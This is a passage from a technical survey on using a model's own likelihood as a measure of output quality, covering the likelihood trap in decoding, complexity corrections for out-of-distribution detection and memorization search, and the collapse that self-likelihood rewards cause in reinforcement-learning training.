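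For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a reasonable continuation about the team's form had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that copied the prompt's opening sentence scored −14. For a prompt about a telephone menu, the scores were −229 for gibberish, −86 for a sensible continuation and −23 for a repetition.

Higher likelihood generally went with higher quality up to the turning point, above which the relationship reversed. Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay above that point, so ordinary samples almost never reach it. Searching for high likelihood, or training that rewards it, pushes outputs into that region. A test on ordinary samples could therefore suggest that likelihood is a sound measure of quality, even though it becomes a bad one when optimized.

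Knowing where the turning point is does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that rejected every text above it and favoured the more likely of the rest. Human raters still preferred the output of simpler methods that adjust the probabilities one token at a time.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose a reason for the turning point. People use language to pass on information, so a text with too little information is dull and one with too much is hard to follow. They therefore predict that human-like text has a negative log-probability close to the model's entropy. To test this, they collected ratings for more than 3,000 stories and news summaries produced by people and by several decoding methods. Both the human texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated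 machine texts tended to be far more probable. Ratings were significantly higher within one standard deviation of the entropy than outside it, and the pattern remained after dividing by length.

The information content of human-written text was bound to be close to the models' entropy to some extent, because the models learned from similar text. The ratings of machine-written text are better evidence, but they show only that text with information content far from the entropy is likely to be bad.

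### Can a mode be good?

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) defend high-likelihood text in *MAP's not dead yet*. They argue that bad modes (most probable texts) come from a tiny amount of bad data and would appear even in a model that had learned its data perfectly. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples contains one of ten equally likely bad texts instead. Each good abstract has a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/2^{100}$, and each bad text has a probability of $\epsilon/10$. The bad texts become the most probable once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $8\times10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the mode is bad, yet a trillion samples from the model would contain only about one bad text.

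For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the same calculation gives a threshold of one in three. The danger therefore grows with the number of good answers, which fits the results for longer sentences in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment. Yoshida and colleagues found that in their translation model, the probability of an empty output fell for longer sentences, but more slowly than the probability of any particular good translation.

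Other kinds of noise make the mode better than the samples. If a model has learned from 100-word stories with a random spelling mistake in one word in ten, a sample contains ten mistakes on average, and only one in 38,000 contains none. But each word is more likely to be right than wrong, so the most probable story has no mistakes.

If a few bad texts are hiding the good ones, excluding them should reveal a good mode. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable translation of an exact length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the search found:

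| Required length | Most probable translation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| any | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 tokens | Four people died | −9.22 |
| 8 tokens | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 12 tokens | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

When the outputs were long enough, the most likely ones were nearly always fluent and relevant, and the same was true for a model that writes short stories. Excluding empty outputs therefore revealed no further fault. However, the exact search was only feasible for lengths of up to 12 tokens, which is too short for a repetition loop to develop.

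For longer answers from LLaMA-7B, a general language model from Meta, researchers used an approximate search guided by a classifier that predicted whether an answer would turn out well. Human raters preferred the guided answers 55% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. The classifier had learned from a reward model's scores, so the search used an outside judgement of quality as well as LLaMA-7B's own likelihood. The result shows that some answers are both likely and good, but searching by likelihood alone did not find them.

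The original result is also hard to explain by bad data. *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Welleck and Cho, 2021) notes that Stahlberg and Byrne's models were never trained on an empty sequence, so the probability of an empty translation must have come from the models themselves. The arithmetic still holds, because a neural network never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, and a little probability on a few short texts has the same effect as a few bad examples.

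Kulikov and colleagues looked for the source of such errors using an artificial language with about 12 million possible sequences, few enough to list them all. They found that the most probable sequences could get lost at every stage, from collecting the data to training the model and searching its output. The problem was worst when the language combined regular patterns with arbitrary exceptions, as real language does.

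### Instruction-tuned and newer models

Most of these experiments used models that only continue text. Chatbots are trained further on instructions and answers, which makes empty modes much less common. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the exact mode for each of 1,000 instructions. It was empty for 70.7% of them under the original LLaMA-7B, but for only 16% under Alpaca and 7.7% under Guanaco, two versions tuned to follow instructions. The remaining empty modes were mostly for open-ended requests with many good answers. Some of the non-empty modes had other faults. For 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable answer was a placeholder for "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

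Instruction tuning also reduces repetition, provided the examples are not repetitive themselves. Li and colleagues measured the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output from Llama 2 7B. It was 47.8% before tuning, 15.1% after tuning on the Alpaca examples, and 54.1% after tuning on instruction examples made from Wikipedia text, which is more repetitive. Increasing model size alone helped less. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

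Aboulalaâ reports that developers of conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026 because of the likelihood trap. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still lists repetitive and predictable language as a common result of always choosing the most probable continuation. It also notes that greedy decoding remains widely used, including in Google's report on its Gemini models.

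Tests of likelihood in newer models are less direct. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the log-likelihoods that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini assigned to two answers to a puzzle about trains. The model's greedy answer scored −32.8 and the reference solution −52.6, so the reference was not a more probable answer that greedy decoding had missed. The test covered only one puzzle and two answers, so the most probable answer could still be something else, even an empty answer.

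Bad modes will probably be hard to eliminate, especially for long answers. If a model's answers are 500 tokens long and average only half a bit per token, a typical one has a probability of $2^{-250}$, or about $5.5\times10^{-76}$. An empty answer would need only a slightly higher probability to beat it. Greedy decoding can still produce a fluent answer from such a model, because it returns an empty answer only if the end marker is the most probable first token.

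## Can complexity be subtracted from the likelihood?

One can estimate how much of an image's likelihood comes from its simplicity and subtract that part, instead of keeping the likelihood and changing the target as a two-sided score does. This requires a second score that depends almost entirely on simplicity. Researchers have used file compressors, a second model, and part of the first model's own error to get one.

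### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues, who had linked likelihood to compressed file size, subtracted one from the other. If $L(x)$ is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits per pixel value, their score is

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

with the log-likelihood also taken per pixel value. A high score marks an image as unfamiliar.

Glow averages 2.39 bits per value for house numbers and 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs. If a compressor needs 3.2 bits per value for a house number and 5.0 for a photograph, subtracting those figures from Glow's averages gives scores of −0.81 and −1.54. Glow improves on the compressor by more for the photograph, so the photograph now looks more familiar.

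The score can also flag images at both extremes of complexity. A flat-colour image can be described with three numbers, which takes about 0.01 bits per value. Glow needed 0.589 bits per value for one such image, so its score is about 0.58. For random noise, no lossless code can average less than 8 bits per value. A compressor that stores the raw values when it can't shrink them needs barely more than that, and a model trained on photographs will usually need more than the compressor, so the score is again positive.

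A code length is a negative log-probability, so the compressor implies a distribution $p_0$ of its own, and the score for a whole image is a likelihood ratio:

$$S(x)=\log_2\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}$$

Serrà and colleagues treat the compressor as a universal model, suited to all kinds of images, and the trained network as a specialized one. If both models are equally plausible beforehand, a score above zero means that the universal model explains the image better. Zero is therefore a natural threshold, but their tests used the score only to rank images.

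The table shows detection scores for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| Unfamiliar data | Glow, likelihood | Glow, two-sided | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
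| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.585 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction fixes the house-number failure and also helps with faces, where the two-sided test did worse than chance. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain some of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. For TinyImageNet under PixelCNN++, it makes detection worse. TinyImageNet pictures have slightly larger files than CIFAR-10 pictures on average, so subtracting the file size makes them look more familiar.

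### Comparing with a background model

A medical program that identifies bacteria from their DNA will meet kinds that were missing from its training data, and it should flag them. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 250-letter DNA fragments from ten groups of bacteria known before 2011, then tested it on 60 groups discovered from 2016 onwards. The likelihood alone had a detection score of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, so a fragment from an unknown group could get a high likelihood just because of that share.

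To solve this, they trained a second model of the same design on copies of the data in which they had replaced a random fraction of the letters, often 10% to 20%. This breaks up the patterns that distinguish one group from another but keeps much of the overall composition, so the second model, $p_0$, learns mainly the background statistics.

To see what the ratio does, split an input into a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, and assume that they are independent. The log-likelihood ratio is then a sum of two differences:

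$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}=\big[\log p(x_B)-\log p_0(x_B)\big]+\big[\log p(x_S)-\log p_0(x_S)\big]$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is zero. Only the meaningful part still counts.

Suppose a model trained on clothing and a background model each score two 784-pixel images, one of a digit and one of a shirt. Both models need 0.2 bits for each black background pixel and 6 bits for each pixel in the digit's strokes, which are new to both. For each fabric pixel, the clothing model needs 5 bits and the background model needs 6.5.

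| | Digit | Shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | 650 | 350 |
| Other pixels | 134 | 434 |
| Bits under the clothing model | 934 | 2,240 |
| Bits under the background model | 934 | 2,891 |
| Log-likelihood ratio in bits | 0 | 651 |

The digit's likelihood is 1,306 bits higher than the shirt's because the digit has more black pixels. The black pixels cancel in the ratio, which is 651 bits higher for the shirt.

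Ren and colleagues found this pattern in real images. The ratios for digits clustered around zero, while those for clothing were mostly positive. The detection score rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for telling digits from clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. For bacteria it rose only to 0.755, although the ratio was roughly independent of the share of G and C bases. Unknown bacteria are often close relatives of known ones, and the method worked better on more genetically distant groups.

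The compressor and the background model both give corrections of the form $\log p(x)-\log q(x)$, where $q$ is a reference with the same unwanted bias as $p$. (Serrà and colleagues use the opposite sign.) This form does not guarantee good results. An ideal classifier trained to tell original pictures from damaged ones would learn the ratio $p/p_0$, but when Ren and colleagues trained a classifier this way on clothing, it scored 0.455 on digits, slightly worse than chance. They suggest that the features that reveal damage may not carry over to unfamiliar pictures.

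The two references also behave differently when the way of recording an image changes. If the reference is a second density, the factor that Le Lan and Dinh identified cancels, but a PNG compressor has no matching factor to cancel it. For example, relabelling the 256 grey levels in a random order loses no information, and a model's probabilities could be relabelled to match, but neighbouring pixels would no longer have similar values, so the PNG file would grow.

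### Using a diffusion model's own low-noise error

Goodier and Campbell need neither a compressor nor a second network. Their reference is the diffusion model's own error at low noise levels, the part that fine detail affects most. If $\mathcal{L}_{<k}$ is the average error over noise levels up to $k$, and $\mathcal{L}_{<T}$ is the average over all levels, their score is

$$\mathcal{L}_{<k}-\mathcal{L}_{<T}$$

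Each average stands in for a negative log-likelihood, so the difference has the same form as the log-likelihood ratio. A low value marks an image as unfamiliar.

Suppose a clothing picture has an average error of 0.60 at low noise levels and 0.30 overall, while a digit has 0.40 and 0.25. The digit looks more familiar by overall error because its error is lower. The corrected score subtracts the overall error from the low-noise error, which gives 0.30 for the clothing and 0.15 for the digit, so the clothing now ranks as more familiar.

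For a model trained on clothing, the detection score for digits rose from 0.784 to 1.000 when the low-noise part covered at most a third of the noise levels. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it rose from 0.941 to at most 0.964. The 0.941 is puzzling because the same model had a lower average error on house numbers than on CIFAR-10, so treating high error as a sign of unfamiliarity should have given a score below 0.5. The score would make sense if low error was treated as the sign instead, but then the uncorrected score relied on the complexity bias. The gain for this pair is therefore weak evidence that the correction removes the bias.

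### Ratios for text

Researchers who use likelihood to find memorized text face the same problem, because trivial repetition also scores highly. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) searched GPT-2's outputs for memorized passages. They ranked the outputs by how surprising each one's likelihood was compared with a reference.

One of these references is zlib, a common compression program. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023), which applies the same idea to program code, writes the score as

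$$\frac{\log(\text{perplexity})}{\text{zlib size in bits}}$$

where log perplexity is the average negative log-likelihood per token. A low value suggests memorization. Suppose two generated texts are equally long. One repeats a single line and has a log perplexity of 0.2 and a zlib size of 400 bits. The other is a block of contact details, with a log perplexity of 0.4 and a zlib size of 3,200 bits. By perplexity alone, the repeated line looks more thoroughly memorized. The zlib scores are 0.0005 and 0.000125, so the contact details now stand out. They are hard to compress, and a model is unlikely to predict them so well unless it has seen them before.

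A smaller language model can replace zlib. A small and a large model trained on the same data will both predict a standard software licence well, since it appears in so many files. If only the large model predicts a passage well, it has probably memorized that passage. The small model serves the same purpose as Ren and colleagues' background model.

Carlini and colleagues combined six rankings with three ways of generating text and checked 100 candidates from each combination. More than 600 of the 1,800 candidates were word-for-word copies of training text, and the share was 67% in the best combination. One text contained a person's name, address and telephone number.

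#### Ranking answers

For multiple-choice questions, the reference can be the same model scoring each answer without the question. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The sensible answer is the whirlpool bath, but "whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase in any context, and much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which is not one of the options.

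Their score divides out how common the phrase is:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{short generic prompt})}$$

This is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. The generic prompt can be as short as "the answer is:". Holtzman and colleagues use a generic prompt rather than none because GPT-2 and GPT-3 give erratic probabilities to short answers without context.

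The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly with each of three methods for choosing the answer.

| Test | Likelihood | Likelihood per token | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
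| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (endings of passages) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Mutual information was best or joint best on 10 of 16 tests with this model. It lost on HellaSwag, where many wrong endings fit the topic but are strange in themselves. An ending's probability without the passage helps to identify these endings, but the ratio divides that probability out. Mutual information also lost on ARC Easy, where many correct answers are stock phrases, which the ratio penalizes. The correction therefore removes some information about whether a text is well formed, along with the bias.

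Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to competition between wordings, and tested this by reversing the COPA questions. They measured how probable the effect is given each cause, instead of how probable each cause is given the effect, so that the model scores the same words for every option and no wordings compete. Averaged over eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain likelihood by only about 0.7 percentage points, while using mutual information on the original questions raised it by 2.9. Competition may explain part of the gain, but this test leaves most of it unexplained.

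*Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) extends the score from a short, fixed list of options that a person wrote to text that a model generates, so the ratio may have to work on much stranger texts.

### The same ratio during sampling

Many image generators already use mutual information while they draw. In classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at each denoising step, one with the prompt $c$ and one without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

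$$\nabla\log p(x)+w\,\big[\nabla\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x)\big]$$

The bracket is the gradient of the pointwise mutual information between picture and prompt. With $w=1$, the sampler follows the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger $w$ moves it further towards pictures that the prompt makes more probable. A plain background is probable with or without a prompt for a dog, so it gains little from the bracket, while a recognizable dog gains a lot. Consistent with this, Falkiewicz and colleagues found that their ranking of photographs lost most of its preference for simple pictures when they gave more weight to the effect of the label.

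Contrastive decoding does something similar for text, with a large language model as $p$ and a small one as $q$. At each position it prefers the token with the highest $\log p-\log q$. Both models tend to favour repetition and stock phrases, so these gain little. But the ratio alone would be dangerous, as three possible next tokens show:

| Token | Large model | Small model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
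| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 1,000 |

Token C has the highest ratio even though the large model gives it almost no probability. Contrastive decoding therefore first discards every token whose probability under the large model is too far below that of the most probable token. A cutoff at one tenth of the top probability removes C, which leaves B with the highest ratio. Guidance has a milder safeguard, since its formula still includes the likelihood of the picture given the prompt.

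### How much to subtract

Subtracting the compressed size removes the effect of complexity only if complexity adds the same number of bits to the model's size and the compressor's. Suppose the compressor always needs 1.5 times as many bits as the model. The painted wall from the earlier example takes 96 bits under the model and 144 compressed, a saving of 48. The gravel takes 384 and 576, a saving of 192. If the saving is the score, the gravel scores higher than the wall, so the bias towards simple images becomes a bias towards complex ones, even though the model's proportional advantage is the same for both.

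Dividing the two code lengths, as the zlib score does, avoids this error because both patches score 1/1.5. But Rao and Moyer show that plain division can also go wrong. To identify a rectified-flow model's training images, they divided its reconstruction error by $C^\beta$, where $C$ is the compressed size, and estimated the exponent $\beta$ that best fitted the data.

| Compressor | Best exponent, CIFAR-10 | Best exponent, TinyImageNet |
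|---|---|---|
| PNG | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| WebP | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| JPEG | 1.08 | 1.14 |

With PNG on CIFAR-10, an image with twice the file size has an error about 1.4 times as large. Dividing the error by the full file size would therefore give the more complex image a score about 30% lower than the simpler one's. Rao and Moyer chose JPEG because error was roughly proportional to file size on both datasets (an exponent close to 1), so they could divide by file size without fitting an exponent.

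That correction raised the detection score for training images from 0.751 to 0.849 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.764 to 0.930 on TinyImageNet. With at most 1% of other images wrongly flagged as training images, the share of training images correctly identified rose from 3% to 28% on CIFAR-10 and from 5% to 50% on TinyImageNet. The training images and the others came from the same datasets, so these gains do not depend on comparing different kinds of pictures. However, Rao and Moyer say the method does not apply to flow models that work on latents, as the generator in Kim and Cho's experiments does.

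The choice of compressor matters for Serrà and colleagues' score too. These are the detection scores with Glow:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

FLIF almost always produced the smallest files, but it did not give the best detection for every dataset. With JPEG2000, a model trained on clothing failed completely to separate digits from clothing. Detection also depends on the model. The smallest of three Glow models scored 0.765 on SVHN, and the largest scored 0.950.

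A background model's settings need tuning, because an untuned model can do worse than chance. When Ren and colleagues varied the amount of damage and the strength of a penalty on large weights, the detection score on a validation set of unfamiliar pictures, which showed letters, ranged from 0.358 to 0.798. They used these pictures to help choose the settings. When they used artificially damaged clothing pictures instead, the final score on digits was still 0.958, so a developer may not need real examples of unfamiliar data.

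The reference also determines how the score treats visual noise. In a background model trained with 30% of pixels replaced at random, every grey level should keep a probability of at least 0.3/256, so a stray speckle adds no more than about 10 bits to the negative log-likelihood. The main model can add far more, and the ratio then falls with every speckle. Goodier and Campbell's score can instead rate a picture as more familiar when fine static is added. This happens when the static raises the low-noise error, which counts fully in the first average and only partly in the second, but barely changes the error at higher noise levels.

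### Does the JPEG correction fail?

Lu and colleagues report a result that seems to count against all compression-based corrections. In a correction inspired by Serrà and colleagues, they combined Glow's likelihood with JPEG size and ranked CIFAR-10 images by the result. The ranking correlated at 0.96 with simplicity as measured by JPEG, and at 0.98 with the ranking from an uncorrected PixelCNN++. They conclude that the correction can improve detection without removing the underlying bias.

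The paper gives no formula for the combined score, and the sign is crucial. It defines "JPEG complexity" as the negative of the compressed length, so a larger value means a simpler image. There are at least three ways to combine this quantity with the likelihood:

| Combined score | Meaning of a 0.96 correlation with simplicity |
|---|---|
| $\log p(x)+\text{length}$ | The correction was too weak, and simple images still rank first |
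| $\log p(x)-\text{length}$ | The score added a second preference for simple images to the first |
| $-\log p(x)-\text{length}$ | The correction was too strong, since here a high score means unfamiliar |

The top row has the correct sign for subtracting complexity. The middle row adds the likelihood and "JPEG complexity" as the paper defines it. The bottom row is Serrà and colleagues' original score. If the likelihood is in bits and the JPEG size is in bytes, the correction is only an eighth as strong as intended.

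The middle row is a serious possibility because the correlation is so high. A working correction should weaken the link with JPEG simplicity, but 0.96 is higher than the correlation for any uncorrected model in the same comparison. The highest of those was 0.90, for PixelCNN++. Without the formula, we can't conclude from this result that subtracting complexity fails.

Lu and colleagues' broader concern is still reasonable, because Serrà and colleagues' tests mostly compare different datasets. A correction could separate house numbers from photographs and still rank plain photographs above detailed ones. A direct test would check whether the corrected score is unrelated to file size among images of the same kind. Neither paper clearly reports such a test.

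### What a high ratio means

A ratio measures how much better one model predicts an output than a reference model does. This depends on what the model has learned that the reference hasn't, which may have little to do with quality. Under Ren and colleagues' ratio, the highest-scoring clothing pictures were standard shirts and bags that contrasted strongly with the background. The lowest-scoring were unusual designs, such as striped dresses and sandals with high straps. A good photograph of an unusual dress would therefore score below a dull one of an ordinary shirt.

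With text, a high ratio can indicate copying. Carlini and colleagues used ratios because memorized passages stand out on them, so the highest-scoring text may be a memorized string such as someone's telephone number. Mutual information cancels much of the advantage of text that repeats itself, because the repetition is predictable with or without the prompt. But it still rewards copying from the prompt, because the copied text is far more probable with the prompt than without it. The continuation that copied the opening sentence about the Atlanta Falcons would probably score well on mutual information, as it did on likelihood.

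These weaknesses matter more when a ratio serves as a training reward, because training can push the model toward whatever the reference predicts badly. A detector only has to rank the images it is given, most of which are ordinary pictures. A model in training can produce images unlike anything in its own training data or the reference's.

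## What does a model become when it is rewarded with its own likelihood?

Under a likelihood reward, the distribution that training moves the policy towards depends on whether the scorer is a frozen copy of the model or the live policy, whose scores change as it trains, and on whether the developer adds a KL penalty. The derivations below treat one prompt at a time, use natural logarithms and assume that the policy can represent any distribution over outputs. The frozen model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference for the penalty and, when the scorer is frozen, also the scorer.

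### A frozen scorer

Without a penalty, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The expected reward is a weighted average of fixed scores, so it can't exceed the highest score. The best policy therefore gives all its probability to the scorer's most likely output. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) make the same argument one token at a time, where the best policy always picks the scorer's most likely token, as greedy decoding does. They call the resulting drift towards stock phrases "triviality bias".

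With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimum is less extreme. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation for any reward $R$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\lambda\Big(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero and solving gives

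$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

If the reward is $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the exponential becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/\beta}$, so

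$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) calls this the power distribution. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not change the direction, because the reward and the reference rank the outputs in the same order.

Suppose a model can draw 991 different pictures for a prompt. One is plain and has a probability of 0.01. The other 990 are detailed and have a probability of 0.001 each.

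| $\beta$ | Exponent | Plain picture's probability relative to each detailed one | Plain picture's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 | 10 times | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 100 times | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1,000 times | 50% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 100,000 times | 99% |

Nearly everything the model drew at the start was detailed, but no single detailed picture was as probable as the plain one.

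*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that adding the reference's log-likelihood to a reward is equivalent to changing the reference's temperature, the setting that makes sampling more or less concentrated. This temperature applies to whole outputs, whereas the usual setting applies to one token at a time. Suppose the model makes the picture piece by piece, and the first piece determines whether it will be plain (1%) or detailed (99%). Squaring the probabilities of each piece and rescaling cuts the plain picture's share to 0.01%. Doing the same with the probabilities of whole pictures raises it to 9%, because the probability of a detailed start is spread evenly over 990 pictures. Tomihari and Sato prove that, compared with token-level temperature, the power distribution (whole-output probabilities raised to a power and rescaled) gives more weight to tokens with fewer or more predictable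 continuations. A self-likelihood reward can therefore make detailed outputs less likely where an ordinary low temperature would not.

### A live scorer

If the reward is the log-likelihood that the current policy assigns to its own outputs, the expected reward is the policy's negative entropy, $\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$. This is highest for any policy that always produces the same output, so a policy that draws one detailed picture every time scores as well as one that draws only the plain picture. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that rewarding low token entropy amounts to minimizing the policy's entropy. It also shows, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding self-certainty or the mean token log-probability lowers the policy's entropy.

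Because so many end points are equally good, the starting policy determines which one training reaches. Under an idealized update rule called natural policy gradient, the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially. A ratio of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million at equal intervals, so the output that starts with the highest probability ends up with all of it. He et al. call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. In real training, the policy samples only a few outputs at a time, so another output can take the lead by chance.

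Adding a KL penalty turns the objective into

$$(1-\beta)\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)\;+\;\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

When $\beta$ is below 1, the first term still favours concentrating on a single output, and the second makes the reference's mode the best choice. At exactly 1 the first term vanishes, which leaves the objective for a frozen scorer without a penalty, and the optimum is again the reference's mode. Above 1, the first term favours variety, and the same Lagrangian method gives

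$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,\beta/(\beta-1)}$$

This is the frozen-scorer result with $\beta-1$ in place of $\beta$, so using a live scorer in effect lowers the penalty's weight by 1. In the example, the plain picture's share is 9% at $\beta=2$, 50% at 1.5, 99% at 1.25 and 100% at 1 or below.

Applying He and colleagues' single-round training formula repeatedly shows the effect of the lost penalty. Suppose that in each round the policy trains to its optimum against the current scores, which are then recomputed with the new policy. For the full log-likelihood, the exponent is $1+\frac1\beta$ after the first round, $1+\frac1\beta+\frac1{\beta^2}$ after the second, and so on. At $\beta=2$ this gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. At $\beta=1$ the exponent rises by 1 every round, without limit.

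When $\beta$ is below 1, training can stop at any policy that always produces the same output, even if that output isn't the reference's mode. Each of these policies is a local optimum, meaning that any small change lowers the objective. A policy that has already collapsed onto the wrong output can therefore stay there despite the penalty.

### The effective size of the penalty

These formulas assume that the reward is the log-likelihood of the whole output. Many developers instead divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, $T$. He and colleagues show that the reward then adds only $1/(\beta T)$ to the exponent, so the penalty acts as if its weight were about $\beta T$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues train with $\beta=0.005$, which acts like a weight of 5 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. At that weight, the exponent with a live scorer would be only 1.25.

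GRPO changes the balance again because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. If the mean log-probabilities in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, the division multiplies the reward by 20 and reduces the penalty's effective weight from 5 to 0.25, well inside the range where a live scorer leads to collapse. As the policy sharpens, the scores in a group usually move closer together, so the division magnifies them more and weakens the penalty further. Because the standard deviation changes during training, the closed-form optimum is only a rough guide to a GRPO run, but it does show that a published value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the outputs and the spread of the rewards.

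### Only differences within a group count

GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, so likelihood could track quality well across prompts and still be useless as a reward. Suppose a model's pictures score around −100 for prompts it handles well and around −200 for prompts it handles badly. Score and quality would be strongly correlated over all the pictures, but the subtraction removes the difference between prompts.

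In standard GRPO, even the size of a score difference within a group hardly matters. In the example with 991 pictures, a group of 16 samples has about a 15% chance of containing the plain picture. If the plain picture appears once, its advantage is 3.87 and each detailed picture's is −0.26. These advantages would be the same if the plain picture were only 1% more probable than each detailed one, rather than ten times as probable. Groups without the plain picture produce no update from the reward because all their scores are equal, so nearly every group that does produce an update moves the policy towards the plain picture.

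Real scores vary for several reasons, and the largest source of variation dominates the update. Suppose a plain background adds 0.30 to a picture's score and drawing the requested object correctly adds 0.05. A wrong picture with a plain background then scores 0.25 higher than a correct one with a cluttered background, and GRPO makes the wrong one more probable.

Lee and colleagues studied this in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator. They generated 16 images for each prompt, scored them by denoising self-confidence, and measured their complexity by the logarithm of the PNG file size. They used two sets of prompts, one for images of particular combinations of objects and the other for images containing written text.

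| Within groups of pictures for the same prompt | Objects | Written text |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between self-confidence and complexity | −0.75 | −0.74 |
| Pairs in which the more correct picture had the higher self-confidence | 48% | 51% |

Complexity accounted for about 56% of the variation in the score, while correctness had almost no effect. Scores computed with and without the prompt had a correlation of 0.999 within groups, so the score contained almost no information about whether a picture matched its prompt.

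### Sharpening as self-improvement

A policy that moves towards its reference model's most likely answer learns nothing new, but it might still give better answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model can contain good answers that are hard to find by sampling. Computing the likelihood of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. Training could do this search once, in a process the paper calls sharpening, so that users would not have to repeat it for each question.

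The formal target is a model that gives at least $1-\delta$ of its probability to the base model's most likely answer, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. In practice, more than half is enough. If a complete answer has more than half the probability, then its next token also has more than half at every step, so greedy decoding will find it.

The theory studies two ways to reach the target. In the first, the developer samples $N$ answers to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes the model on these answers. The number of samples this needs grows with the coverage coefficient, the average over prompts $x$ of one divided by the probability of the most likely answer $y^*(x)$:

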